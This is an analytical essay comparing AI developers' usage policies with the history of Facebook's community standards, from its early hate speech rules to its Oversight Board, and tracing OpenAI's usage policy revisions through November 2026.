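# How AI usage policies change, and what the history of platform community standards predicts

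## What usage policies and community standards are

A usage policy is the public document in which an artificial intelligence (AI) developer lists what people may not do with its models. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google and Meta each publish one. Typical rules prohibit writing malware, inciting violence, running scams or producing sexual material about children. The policy is contractually binding, so a user who breaks it can lose access to the service. Usage policies also change often. The changelog at the foot of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has 14 entries, the earliest from February 2021.

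Social media companies have a longer record with such documents. For about two decades, Facebook and its competitors have written, revised and enforced community standards, which are a platform's public rules on what users may post and how they may behave. If AI developers face similar pressures, that record may help predict what they will do with their own rules. But both industries spread their rules over several documents that outsiders easily confuse, so any comparison has to compare documents of the same kind.

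### The documents and their readers

The terms of service, or terms of use, are the contract between a company and its user. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover billing, ownership of outputs, liability and arbitration. They also require the user to comply with the usage policies, which makes the list of prohibited uses on a separate web page binding, and they allow OpenAI to suspend or terminate an account for a breach. The company drafts both documents. Klyman (2024) pointed out in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that corporate customers may negotiate a more permissive license, but individual users cannot.

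Further documents can take precedence over the contract. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) prevail over the main agreement where the two conflict. Companies do not always say which document prevails. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) examines 27 public documents from six US companies to learn when the companies report users to the police. No company clarified whether its broad provisions on sharing data or its narrower safety notices took precedence.

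The usage policy, which many companies call an acceptable use policy, covers fewer subjects than the terms but applies to many people. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as of November 2026, applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including people who use the Claude app, developers who build software on the model, and those developers' customers. Someone chatting with a retailer's help bot may therefore fall under an AI company's rules without seeing that company's name. Anthropic divides the policy into prohibitions for everyone, requirements for high-risk uses such as medical advice or credit decisions, and additional guidelines for cases such as consumer chatbots and products for minors.

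Community standards are the equivalent rules for a platform, and they mainly govern what users show one another. The two kinds of document sometimes overlap. Midjourney, an image generator, puts its use restrictions in a section of its terms headed "Community Guidelines." An AI-generated picture can fall under a usage policy when someone makes it and under community standards when someone posts it. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) studied 40 social media platforms and found that 25 explicitly applied their existing rules to AI-generated material. The other 15 did not mention it, although their general rules still covered it.

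Companies also have internal guidelines, usually unpublished, that give reviewers, contractors and classifiers more detailed instructions than the public policy does. A classifier is a program that sorts text or images into categories, such as "harassment" and "not harassment." *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) suggests how long internal guidelines may be, since its harassment definition for classifying conversations runs to more than 300 lines. Anthropic's public policy covers harassment in two bullet points, and OpenAI's list of prohibited uses covers it in one word.

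A model specification covers how the model should behave, rather than how its users should. OpenAI publishes such rules mainly in its *Model Spec* (2025), and Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Askell and colleagues wrote mainly for Claude, and they list several Claude models among the contributors. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) names humans as the primary audience and says that any employee may propose changes and that dozens have contributed text. Both companies use their document as a target for training and concede that their models sometimes fall short of it.

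A model specification and a usage policy can differ without contradicting each other. As Klyman noted, many developers train their models to be polite but do not forbid users to generate impolite text. Publishing a specification also does not disclose everything. OpenAI acknowledges that its Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions. Askell and colleagues refer to "more specific guidelines" that Claude should follow. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany objected that the section on these guidelines is brief and abstract, with only a few broad examples.

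| Document | Who writes it | Whom it binds | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | The company | The company and the user, as parties to a contract | Anyone |
| Usage policy | The AI developer | Everyone who uses the model, including through other firms' products | Anyone |
| Community standards | The platform | Everyone with an account | Anyone |
| Internal guidelines | The company | Reviewers and contractors; they also set what classifiers look for | Usually only staff and contractors |
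| Model specification | The AI developer | No user; it sets the target for training the model | Anyone, where the developer publishes it |

### Standards and rules

Any of these documents can contain both standards and rules. A standard, such as "No hateful content," names a value and leaves the judgment to whoever applies it. A rule specifies the facts that decide a case. For example, a rule against hateful content might prohibit comparing people to animals or to a disease on the basis of race, religion or disability.

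Suppose a comedian wants a routine mocking the members of a particular church. Under the standard, a reviewer has to decide whether the mockery amounts to hate, and careful reviewers may disagree. Under the rule, the reviewer only has to look for a listed comparison aimed at a listed group. The answers will be more consistent, but some of them will be wrong in predictable ways. The rule allows a vicious routine that avoids the listed comparisons, and it prohibits a historian from quoting wartime propaganda that uses them.

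Askell and colleagues describe the same trade-off for models. They say clear rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to identify, and are harder to manipulate, but often don't cover every situation and can lead to poor outcomes when people or models follow them rigidly. Anthropic generally prefers judgment and reserves firm rules for certain situations, including those where errors would have severe consequences.

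Actual policies mix rules and standards. Anthropic prohibits promoting "hateful behavior" without defining the phrase, which is a standard. A neighboring clause on discrimination is closer to a rule because it names eight protected attributes, among them caste and disability. But the word "including" before the list leaves it open, so a reader cannot tell whether age counts. OpenAI names only "hate-based violence," so a user has to work out whether a hateful joke might instead count as harassment. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All five prohibited inciting violence or hateful behavior, and the researchers judged most of the clauses fairly vague, with the exception of Anthropic's.

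A company can publish a vaguely worded standard and enforce it through hundreds of lines of internal rules. Reviewers who follow those rules may reach quite consistent decisions, but users cannot foresee them from the text they agreed to.

### One violation in each system

When someone posts a message urging others to attack a religious minority, a classifier or another user may flag it. According to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026), nearly every large platform now has classifiers screen posts first, while people mostly review edge cases, hear appeals and label training data. If the post reaches a reviewer, the reviewer compares it with the platform's internal guidelines. The platform then removes the post or leaves it up, and may also penalize the account. The author can appeal if the platform allows it. Other users may already have seen the message by then.

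Suppose the same person asks a chatbot to write the message. The first obstacle is the model's training. Developers filter some kinds of material out of the training data and use human ratings of the model's answers to make it more likely to refuse harmful requests. If the model refuses, the message is never written.

If the model complies, a separate classifier may still catch the request or the answer, and the service then returns a warning or error message instead of the answer. Anthropic says that such a block does not by itself indicate a violation of its usage policy. Refusals and blocks can also affect permitted requests, and neither is a finding that the user broke the rules.

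A provider has to look at a user's account before finding a violation. Cheon and colleagues describe how automated systems flag a conversation and staff then review it, in some cases to decide whether to tell the police. For ordinary violations, Anthropic reserves the right to warn the user or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access. OpenAI also says users may lose access, and it offers an appeal. Users cannot tell in advance which penalty to expect. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined 21 documents governing six AI services and found that none specified which violations lead to suspension and which to termination.

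### What surveys of the documents found

Klyman made the first large catalogue of usage policies relevant to this history. As of April 2024, it covered 30 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build products such as chatbots. Nineteen of the developers had their headquarters in the United States, and 12 released their models' weights, the files that let others run the models themselves. Only 10 had a standalone policy, while 15 put the restrictions in their terms of service and five put them in a model license.

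Klyman went through every policy line by line, listed 127 distinct prohibited uses, and recorded which of them each of the 30 developers explicitly named. Anthropic named the most, at 69, followed by Cohere and OpenAI with 46 each. The Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates named six. Misinformation and harassment were the most common subjects, appearing in 26 policies each, ahead of privacy, discrimination and child safety with 21 each. Political content appeared in nine policies, medical advice in eight and weapons in seven.

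These counts measure wording as much as strictness. Klyman gave a policy credit for a category only if it used nearly identical language, but all 30 policies also banned unlawful content in general, so even a short policy can cover a great deal. More policies named misinformation than child sexual abuse material, and Klyman took this as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm or legal liability. The general ban weakens that inference because it already covers illegal material. Much misinformation is lawful, so a developer that wants to prohibit it has to name it.

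Klyman also measured how far the policies agreed. For each pair of developers he took the share of the 127 categories that both prohibited or both left out:

agreement = (categories both name + categories neither names) / 127

Anthropic's policy scored below 0.6 for similarity to the policies of each of the six other developers whose models Amazon's cloud service distributed, which suggests that a distributor would have to enforce several substantially different sets of rules. High scores need more careful interpretation because two policies count as agreeing on a topic that neither mentions, so very short policies look alike mainly because of what they omit.

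The policies have changed since 2024, but they still differ in what they cover. Davidson and colleagues found explicit weapons clauses at only two of the five companies they studied, Anthropic and OpenAI, and clauses on sexually explicit content at Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google. As of November 2026, Anthropic still prohibits "erotic chats," while OpenAI's policy has no general ban on sexual content involving consenting adults.

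*I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison with platforms. Besides analyzing users' complaints on Reddit, it compares the contents of 51 web pages, collected in late 2024 from 14 US-based tools that generate text or images, with earlier research on online communities. Only five of the 14 tools had a separate usage policy page. The rest spread their rules across terms of service, support pages and similar places, much as online communities do.

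The subjects also matched, with 13 of the 14 tools prohibiting the same four broad types of content: harmful material, violations of other people's rights, misleading material, and sexual or violent depictions. Platforms vary more in how they treat sexual and violent material, and often let users filter it themselves. AI tools also regulate more stages than platforms do. Ten set explicit rules for what users type in, 13 for what the model produces, and 12 for what users do with the result.

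The AI policies gave less detail on procedure. Five tools' policies explained how to report problematic output in general, a channel on which platforms rely heavily. Five clearly described an appeal outside the courts, usually against account restrictions rather than blocked requests. Seven mentioned automated detection and five mentioned human review. These figures count only what the documents disclose, so a provider whose documents omit human review may still employ reviewers. Gao and colleagues concluded that AI providers model their policies on the more mature frameworks of online communities. They inferred this from similarities between the texts and did not interview the people who drafted them.

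## Facebook's rulebook, 2004 to 2026

Dave Willner wrote Facebook's first detailed content rules and later headed trust and safety, the work of preventing misuse, at OpenAI. His move is one way platform practice could have reached an AI company, though it does not prove that OpenAI copied Facebook.

Facebook's history is also unusually well documented, because researchers interviewed the people who drafted its rules. Klonick's *The Facebook Oversight Board* (2020) draws on conversations with early policy staff and long research inside the company. Kettemann and Schulz's *Setting Rules for 2.7 Billion* (2020) studies the team that revises the rules. Facebook granted access in both cases. It checked Kettemann and Schulz's text for confidential information before publication but asked for no cuts.

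### From one page to 15,000 words

Facebook opened to Harvard students in February 2004, and its first terms of use had no rule on hate speech. The company only reserved the right to delete material that might be offensive, illegal or unsafe. The Future of Free Speech's *Scope Creep* (2023), which traces the hate speech policies of eight platforms version by version, dates Facebook's first hate speech rule to 2005. The rule covered content that was "hateful, or racially, ethnically or otherwise objectionable." In 2009 the company shortened this to "content that is hateful."

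Neither version helped reviewers much. Klonick reports that until early 2010 a few dozen people moderated the whole site, using a one-page list of things to delete, such as "Hitler and naked people," and a general instruction to take down whatever made them feel bad. That instruction was a standard in its simplest form, and it worked tolerably well while reviewers and users were mostly American students or recent graduates with similar reactions.

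In November 2009 Facebook formed a team of about twelve people to specialize in content moderation. Willner had joined about a year earlier, working night shifts in the help center. In 2009 he wrote most of an internal draft of rules, roughly 15,000 words long, meant to ensure that a post got the same decision no matter who reviewed it. Jud Hoffman, a lawyer who became global policy manager, worked with him to turn the draft into instructions for reviewers and to publish a shorter set of rules for users.

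Facebook's internal rules came first, and the public Community Standards partly derived from them. The earliest public version that The Future of Free Speech could trace is from 2011 and prohibited "singling out" people on the basis of nine characteristics, including race, religion and disability. In 2012 Facebook narrowed this to "attacks." By 2018 the internal rules ran to more than 80 pages.

### Why scale turns standards into rules

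Willner first modeled his rules on university anti-harassment codes, since he had recently left college. According to The New Republic's *The Delete Squad* (2013), he soon found that a ban on speech creating a "hostile environment" was too vague for reviewers on three continents. The American legal test is instead whether a speaker intends to incite imminent violence and is likely to do so. European laws give more weight to how speech affects a group's dignity. Both tests depend on facts outside the post, and a reviewer in Dublin or Hyderabad had about 20 seconds to judge it. Willner wanted tests that a reviewer could apply from only the information in a user's complaint.

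The rule on threats shows what he meant. Hoffman's team listed four details that make a threat credible: a time, a place, a method and a target. Facebook removed any post that contained at least three of them. A threat to stab a named person at a particular party met the test, but "I'll get you one day" did not. The rule was easy to apply, but it missed threats from a violent former partner who named only a victim and a weapon.

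The number of posts explains why companies accept such errors. A review of Tarleton Gillespie's book *Custodians of the Internet*, published by the Cato Institute, repeats a calculation by Del Harvey of Twitter. Her figures imply about 500 million tweets a day. If 99.999 percent of them pose no risk to anyone, the remainder is still large:

500,000,000 tweets a day × 0.00001 × 30 days = 150,000 tweets a month

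A few lawyers cannot examine that many cases, so a platform hires many moderators and tries to make their decisions consistent. Facebook opened an office in Dublin in 2009 and one in Hyderabad in 2010. By April 2018 it had 7,500 moderators, according to Fortune (2018).

Reviewers in different countries brought different assumptions to the work. In a 2024 talk, published as a transcript in *Dave Willner on Moderating with AI* (Iyer, 2024), Willner said that when Facebook first outsourced nudity decisions to India, its list of prohibited images ended with an instruction to remove anything else sexually explicit. Reviewers there began removing photographs of people kissing and holding hands.

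Similar backgrounds did not guarantee agreement either. Willner recalled asking 12 full-time employees, some from Stanford and Harvard, which images they would report as child sexual abuse material. They had done this work for a year but agreed only about 40 percent of the time. He did not say whether the figure measured agreement among all 12 or between pairs, and unanimity is much harder to reach. Still, the result suggests reviewers may need detailed rules even for harms that everyone condemns.

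Willner compared rule-writing to technical writing. Reviewers can consistently delete photographs of orange hats, but not of ugly clothes. However, the observable feature may be a poor substitute for the harm. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2017) gives the example of "kalar," a Burmese word that has innocuous uses but that Buddhist nationalists also used as a slur against Muslims. Banning the word would remove both uses, so the company has to add context and exceptions, which make the rulebook longer.

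Human memory limits this growth. Willner estimated that reviewers can use a policy of perhaps five or six pages. He said most people cannot apply a hundred-page document to a thousand decisions a day, so they learn an approximate version and follow it until a supervisor corrects them. He expected large language models to relax this limit because they can consult the whole policy for each decision. If he is right, AI companies may write longer internal rules than Facebook's reviewers could use. The 300-line harassment definition described earlier is consistent with that.

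YouTube's rules developed in much the same way as Facebook's. In 2006 a team of ten reviewers worked from a one-page list, which grew to six pages within months. By 2011, when users were uploading more than twice as much video as two years before, detailed rules and exceptions had largely replaced the early standards. Twitter was slower to start. As of 2013 it banned "direct, specific threats of violence against others" but not hate speech, and it had no comparable review process. This contrast supports the link between enforcement and specific rules, although Twitter's managers were also more committed to leaving speech alone.

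### "I hate Islam" and "I hate Muslims"

Facebook faced complaints about religious hatred before it had detailed rules. During a 2007 controversy over an anti-Islam Facebook group, the legal scholar John Palfrey told The Harvard Crimson that the company would have to decide whether to go further than the law required.

Willner's team eventually decided to prohibit attacks on groups of people but not on institutions or beliefs. According to The New Republic, a user could write "I hate Islam" or "I hate the Pope," but not "I hate Muslims" or "I hate Catholics."

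To apply the distinction, a reviewer first identifies the target. Islam is a religion, so the post attacking Islam stays up. Muslims are people, so the reviewer checks whether the trait that defines them is on the list of protected characteristics. Religion is on the list, so Facebook removes the post attacking Muslims. "I hate Democrats" also attacks people, but political affiliation is not on the list, so that post stays up. The reviewer does not have to decide what the writer intended or how Muslim readers would feel.

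In *Hard Questions*, Monika Bickert, then Facebook's head of global policy, explained that the company allowed a post calling same-sex marriage a sin because it targeted an institution (Bickert, 2018). Facebook would remove the same words if they accompanied a photograph of a same-sex couple, because the picture would change the target.

The distinction allowed religious and political argument and gave Facebook a consistent reason to refuse governments that wanted blasphemy removed. The company relied on it in September 2012, when some people blamed the video *Innocence of Muslims* for deadly riots in Benghazi. Willner's team found that nobody in the video explicitly denigrated Muslims, so Facebook left it up. YouTube also declined to delete the video worldwide, even after the Obama administration asked it to reconsider, but it temporarily restricted access in Egypt and Libya.

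But a hostile user can comply by writing "Islam" and meaning Muslims. Bickert acknowledged that an attack on a belief can feel very personal. The list of protected characteristics caused further problems. The Verge (2016), citing documents published by a German newspaper, reported that Facebook had made migrants a "quasi protected" category after complaints in Germany. Reviewers were to allow "migrants are dirty" but remove "migrants are dirt." Facebook declined to confirm that the documents were authentic. The rules in training slides that ProPublica obtained in 2017 protected white men but not black children, because age was not a protected trait. In March 2020 Facebook added age to the list, but only in combination with another protected characteristic.

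In June 2021 the company made the original limit explicit by defining hate speech as an attack on people "rather than concepts or institutions." The same update added an exception that let it remove attacks on beliefs or practices when they were likely to contribute to imminent physical harm, intimidation or discrimination. The examples included burning religious texts and caricaturing religious figures, as noted in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy's *Facebook Will Now Ban Criticism of "Concepts, Institutions, Ideas, Practices, or Beliefs"*.

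The Future of Free Speech describes the update mainly as a narrowing of the policy, while the blog saw a new ban on criticism. The update's text partly supports both readings. "I hate Islam" remained acceptable by default, but Facebook could remove it if additional information indicated a danger to Muslims. Facebook was again considering consequences, which Willner had thought too subjective for a quick decision, but only in cases with more context.

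### The napalm photograph and revision by incident

In September 2016 the Norwegian author Tom Egeland posted *The Terror of War*, Nick Ut's photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Facebook removed the picture and suspended his account. It also removed the photograph when Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg, and the editor of the newspaper *Aftenposten*, Espen Egil Hansen, posted it. Hansen published a front-page letter to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Within hours the chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, conceded that Facebook did not always get things right and promised to examine the policy.

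A reviewer who removed the photograph was probably following the rules, since it shows a naked child. The rules gave too little weight to its historical importance. Willner argued in his talk that few people would object to allowing Pulitzer Prize-winning photographs. But every reviewer would have to recognize them. Peter Stern, a Facebook policy manager, told Klonick that the controversy had persuaded the company to write new rules for normally prohibited images whose context justified an exception. In October 2016 Facebook announced that it would allow more newsworthy material even when it broke the standards.

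Facebook had probably removed the same photograph thousands of times before. The users who had posted it then did not include a famous author, a newspaper editor or a prime minister, and their complaints had not changed the policy.

The new exception could also help powerful people. The same month, it emerged that Zuckerberg had met employees to discuss why Facebook had left up statements by Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, that broke its hate speech rules. A candidate's statements are almost always newsworthy, so an exception for news favors candidates over ordinary users. Facebook later gave selected prominent accounts extra review through its cross-check program. But Bickert noted that the bullying rules allowed criticism of politicians and celebrities that Facebook would remove if it targeted a private individual.

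Other incidents led to revisions. In 2007 YouTube removed a video of a man being beaten in a cell, then restored it after journalists and protesters explained that an Egyptian activist had posted it to expose police abuse. The company added an exception to its violence rule. During the #MeToo movement, Facebook allowed a survivor's account of sexual abuse that its rules would normally have excluded. In October 2020 it banned Holocaust denial. Zuckerberg had previously argued against a ban, but he said that data on rising anti-Semitic violence had changed his mind.

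The causes of other revisions are less clear. Meta, the name of Facebook's parent company since 2021, lists 25 dated versions of the hate speech policy between May 2018 and February 2024. That is about one every three months, with eight in 2020. A company that edits so often will change something soon after almost any controversy, so timing is weak evidence of cause. The evidence is stronger in the napalm case because the new exception matched the facts of the incident and a manager confirmed the connection.

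Kettemann and Schulz found that Facebook's Product Policy team developed the rules, and they thought this was not a coincidence because the rules were closely tied to the platform itself. According to Klonick, Facebook's leaders had earlier handled content moderation as a matter of customer service or safety, but after the napalm controversy they began to treat it as part of the product.

### Publication and the Oversight Board

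Before April 2018, users could read only a "relatively brief and general version" of the rules, according to a Reuters report excerpted by infoDOCKET (2018). That month, Bickert (2018) announced the release of the guidelines Facebook's reviewers used in *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process*. Users also gained the right to appeal decisions on individual posts. Bickert (2018) emphasized in an accompanying question-and-answer page that the published standards had long been in place.

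Commentators disagreed about what prompted the release. CJR's *Facebook pulls back the curtain on what kinds of speech it tolerates* (2018) began with the internal rules that *The Guardian* had published the year before. Bateyko (2018) wrote in *Week in Review* that people saw the change as a response to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consulting firm improperly obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Bickert also told Fortune that the company wanted to involve users in how the rules developed. Klonick emphasizes years of demands from academics, civil society groups, journalists and users.

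After an earlier leak, in 2012, critics ridiculed a manual that an outside firm had written for moderators. Facebook fired the firm and Willner tried to make the rules more objective, but the company did not publish its guidelines until 2018. The 2017 leak may have contributed to the decision to publish, though by 2018 Facebook also faced a privacy scandal and a new German law that threatened large fines for leaving illegal posts online.

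Even after the release, the public text did not fully describe how Facebook enforced its rules. According to Bateyko, it was 27 pages long and the internal document was more than 80, though different layouts could explain some of the gap. The Future of Free Speech recounts a clearer discrepancy, which *The Washington Post* reported in December 2020. Facebook had begun prioritizing the removal of hate speech against black people over hate speech against white people, men and Americans. The published policy protected every race, so readers could not have learned of the difference from it.

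The public rules nevertheless became much more detailed. In August 2018 Facebook defined an "attack" for the first time and sorted attacks into three tiers:

- violent or dehumanizing speech, and mockery of hate crimes or their victims
- statements of inferiority, contempt or disgust
- calls for exclusion or segregation, and slurs

Facebook originally described the tiers as levels of severity, but never explained whether they carried different penalties. It added harmful stereotypes to its definition of hate speech in 2020. The Future of Free Speech concluded that adding detail narrowed the policy in a few cases but usually extended it to more speech.

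Once Facebook published its rules, outsiders could criticize them but had no power over them. In April 2018 Zuckerberg suggested an independent body, "almost like a Supreme Court," that could make final decisions about speech. In November he announced what became the Oversight Board, which would hear appeals over individual posts and recommend changes to policy. Klonick considers several possible motives, including goodwill, publicity and having someone else to blame for unpopular decisions. She also argues that the Board could help Facebook in disputes with regulators and strengthen the trust that keeps users, and therefore advertisers, on the site.

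The Board has more authority over posts than over policy. Its charter lets it uphold or overturn Facebook's decisions, as a decision from Myanmar sets out (Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, 2022). Its bylaws exclude some kinds of content, as well as cases that conflict with the company's legal obligations. It can hear only a tiny fraction of disputes, since users appealed 40.9 million removals in six months of 2019.

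The Board can affect many more users when a case changes the rules. It overturned Facebook's removal of a meme criticizing the Turkish government over the Armenian genocide, and in November 2021 the company added an exception for satire. But Meta can accept a recommendation only in part. The Board asked it to report how often governments requested removals under the Community Standards rather than national law. In its update for the second half of 2025, Meta still described its commitment as "implementing in part," and marked the work complete.

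### The loosening of January 2025 and the position now

On January 7, 2025, two months after Trump won a second term, Meta rewrote its hate speech policy and renamed it "hateful conduct." Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, compared the two versions for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms. Meta had deleted its statement that hate speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion," along with every reference to offline violence. The deleted sentences explained the harm the rule was supposed to prevent, though they did not prohibit anything.

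Meta also began allowing users to allege "mental illness or abnormality" on the basis of gender or sexual orientation, citing political and religious debate. Slurs, blackface and Holocaust denial remained prohibited (Fortune, 2025). Zuckerberg cited "recent elections" as a catalyst for the changes. This supports a political reading, but it does not show how much his own views, pressure from the incoming administration, or the commercial value of good relations with it each contributed.

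The revision also shows that a policy can become more permissive by becoming more specific. Meta added detail by describing particular accusations that users could make, and the policy then protected fewer people. Counting words or clauses would not show whether the policy had become stricter.

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy for advertisements prohibits advertisers from using slurs in any context, even where ordinary users may use them. Meta may have a stronger commercial reason to keep advertisements inoffensive because it earns money from them and chooses to show them to people.

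Meta has also tightened at least one rule since 2025. According to The Intercept's *Facebook and Instagram Tighten Censorship Rules for Saying "Antifa"* (2026), the company changed its internal policy in spring 2026 to restrict posts that combine the word "antifa," short for antifascist, with certain signs of a threat. Penalties include suppressing comments and banning users. Many American conservatives would welcome both this restriction and the January 2025 permissions, although one limits speech and the other allows more of it.

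As of May 2026, Meta's Community Standards listed about 25 policy areas, including violence, fraud, misinformation and the accounts of people who have died. The Intercept's account of the "antifa" rule came from internal documents, eight years after Facebook published the guidelines its reviewers used.

### Seven predictions for AI developers

Facebook's history suggests seven regularities. They fit Facebook because they come from its record, so a useful test requires evidence from other companies.

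1. **Text becomes more specific as enforcement grows.** As an AI developer enforces its policy against more users, its rules will name more acts and include more definitions and exceptions. A test should cover internal and public documents together, because Facebook shortened the hate speech clause in its terms in the same year that Willner drafted his 15,000 words. Growing enforcement without more detailed rules would count against the prediction.

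2. **Internal guidelines precede and exceed the public text.** Developers will give reviewers or classifiers detailed instructions before they publish comparable rules, and will keep some distinctions private afterward. The prediction fails for a company that enforces only what it has published. Outsiders may need leaks, court records or former employees to find out.

3. **Categories are redrawn after incidents.** Following a widely reported failure, a developer will move a boundary or add an exception in the relevant category. The new wording should match the facts of the incident, since frequent revisions will produce many coincidences.

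4. **Powerful users get exceptions.** Governments, major customers or prominent people will receive permissions or procedures unavailable to others. The comparison has to involve the same conduct, with different treatment because of who is responsible for it.

5. **Leaks force publication.** Within about a year of a leak, the developer will publish a fuller version of the guidelines. Facebook did so after the 2017 leak but not after the one in 2012, which makes this the least secure of the seven. A company that only corrects the leaked rule, or disciplines whoever wrote it, counts against the prediction.

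6. **Reports count company actions before they measure harm.** Early reports will give numbers of banned accounts or blocked requests, while estimates of prevalence will come later, if at all. Facebook reported finding 80.2 percent of the hate speech it removed in the third quarter of 2019 before users flagged it, a figure that omits any hate speech that nobody found. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) now appears twice a year. For an AI developer, a first report that already estimated prevalence would contradict the prediction.

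7. **Rules loosen when political or commercial pressure shifts.** A developer will permit something it used to prohibit after a change of government, a new competitor or a valuable customer alters its incentives. Researchers should identify the pressure before examining the policy, because they could find a plausible pressure behind almost any revision afterward. If the pressure shifts and the rules stay the same, that case counts against the prediction.

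## OpenAI's usage policies, version by version

OpenAI keeps a changelog of its usage policies, which makes them a convenient first test of these predictions. The 14 entries are short, however, and give the company's description of each change instead of the old and new wording. In four of them, OpenAI describes a change as making something clearer.

The changelog may also be incomplete. *Assembling platform governance as private ordering in the age of generative AI* (Su and Chan, 2025) identifies 15 distinct versions of the policy in archived copies from January 2022 to July 2024. The changelog has seven entries for those months, which would account for only eight versions. Some of the extra versions may differ only in small corrections or in how the archive captured the page.

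The dates also don't all mark the same kind of event. The October 29, 2025 entry gives the day the new text took effect, although a printout of the page from OpenAI's website shows the wording was online by October 3. The latest entry gives the day of the announcement, October 21, 2026, and that text took effect on November 20.

### Approval before launch

In 2021 OpenAI's customers were mainly developers who built applications on GPT-3, a text-generating model that preceded ChatGPT. Developers submitted their applications to OpenAI for approval. The rules, called "use case guidelines" until November 2021, told developers which kinds of product the company would accept.

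OpenAI's changelog begins on February 26, 2021, when the company clarified that developers could not build tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts. Two weeks later it added detailed requirements for uses it judged case by case, and in August it added information about generating code. In November it revised its lists of disallowed uses and of uses it would almost always approve.

The ban on tweet generators was a rule in the sense that a reviewer only had to know what the product did to apply it. It excluded a tool for announcing a bakery's opening hours as well as one built to spread rumors. OpenAI gave no reason for the ban in the changelog. But Su and Chan quote a 2022 statement in which the company said its early guidelines addressed risks "that we anticipated based on internal and external research." They also note that in 2019 OpenAI justified restricting GPT-2, an earlier model,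 by warning that people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive language at scale, and a tweet generator would be an obvious way to do that.

Facebook started with a loose standard and wrote detailed rules once its reviewers could no longer agree. OpenAI already had narrow rules when it had few customers. Those rules were workable because OpenAI judged each product before release, and a product is easier to describe in advance than everything its users might write.

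### From approval to monitoring

OpenAI reorganized its rules twice in the first half of 2022, in March around a process called "App Review" and in June by category of application. On October 25 it began letting developers launch applications immediately if they complied with the policies, though they still had to submit them. The company called this an "outcomes-based approach." On November 9, three weeks before releasing ChatGPT, it dropped registration as well and said it would monitor for violations with "a combination of automated and manual methods."

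The changelog does not include a reason for either step. Workload is a likely reason, since a team that can review several hundred applications cannot review several hundred thousand. ChatGPT also made the old procedure less relevant, because its users have no application for OpenAI to examine and the same person may ask for both a recipe and a phishing email.

The change brought OpenAI closer to the platforms, which let users post first and moderate afterward. It also altered what the rules had to describe. A company that approves products can ban a type of product, but one that monitors use sees requests and answers, so it needs rules about content and conduct that a classifier or reviewer can recognize. Developers cannot get past monitoring simply by misdescribing a product on a form, but some harm may occur before anyone notices.

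In February 2023 OpenAI merged its rules for applications with its rules for content. According to Su and Chan, the disallowed uses in the combined policy included illegal activity, child sexual abuse, political campaigning or lobbying, and activity with a high risk of physical harm. OpenAI also gave more specific guidance for industries it considered high risk.

Some product rules remained after the merger. In a copy of the 2023 text, OpenAI required any product that simulated another person to have that person's explicit consent or to carry a label such as "simulated" or "parody." Chatbots that depicted historical public figures were exempt.

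OpenAI's January 10, 2024 rewrite added guidance for particular services. Su and Chan measured a 26.5 percent increase in the policy's word count in early 2024. They also found that over their study period the text became easier to read, according to a formula based on word and sentence length, and its vocabulary became more repetitive. In January 2025, OpenAI revised the policy to clarify prohibitions under applicable laws, the last revision before it replaced this structure.

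### The universal text of October 2025

On October 29, 2025, OpenAI adopted a single set of rules for all its products. It listed 30 prohibited uses under four headings, on protecting people, respecting privacy, keeping minors safe and "empowering" people to make their own decisions. Many entries are only a few words long, such as "academic dishonesty" and "illicit activities, goods, or services." OpenAI also prohibited "unsolicited safety testing" without defining the term.

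The shorter format made the policy on simulated people less specific. Under the 2023 text, the developer of a celebrity chatbot could comply by labeling it a parody. The universal text prohibits using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity." A label presumably still helps, but the developer now has to judge whether it prevents confusion, and the text states no exemption for historical figures. OpenAI replaced a rule with a standard, but the standard applies to anyone who makes a misleading picture or recording, not only to people who build products.

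### Training other models and selling access to OpenAI's

The version in force since November 20, 2026 is again longer than the one before it. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications or as the incorporation of existing principles. The approval requirement for intermediaries is the only one it lists without such a description. However, several of the clarifications change what the policy covers.

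| Subject | Text of October 2025 | Text of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training other models | No clause | No use of OpenAI's models or outputs to help train substitutes for them |
| Services that pass on direct access | No clause | Prior review and approval |
| Children and teenagers | One list of eight items | Four items on sexual abuse and exploitation, five on teenagers' use |
| Automation without human review | "High-stakes decisions" in 13 listed areas | "High-stakes actions" in areas "such as" 12 that it lists |

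The clause on training concerns distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs and so acquires some of the other model's abilities cheaply. Su and Chan report that OpenAI's policies had barred competitors from training on its outputs since 2022, but the universal usage policies did not mention this restriction.

OpenAI now explicitly prohibits using its models to create training data, tasks or grading rubrics for a substitute model, to provide scores or corrections for that model's training, or to select and filter the training material. The ban applies even if someone else trains the model, and it covers outputs that a user obtained for another purpose.

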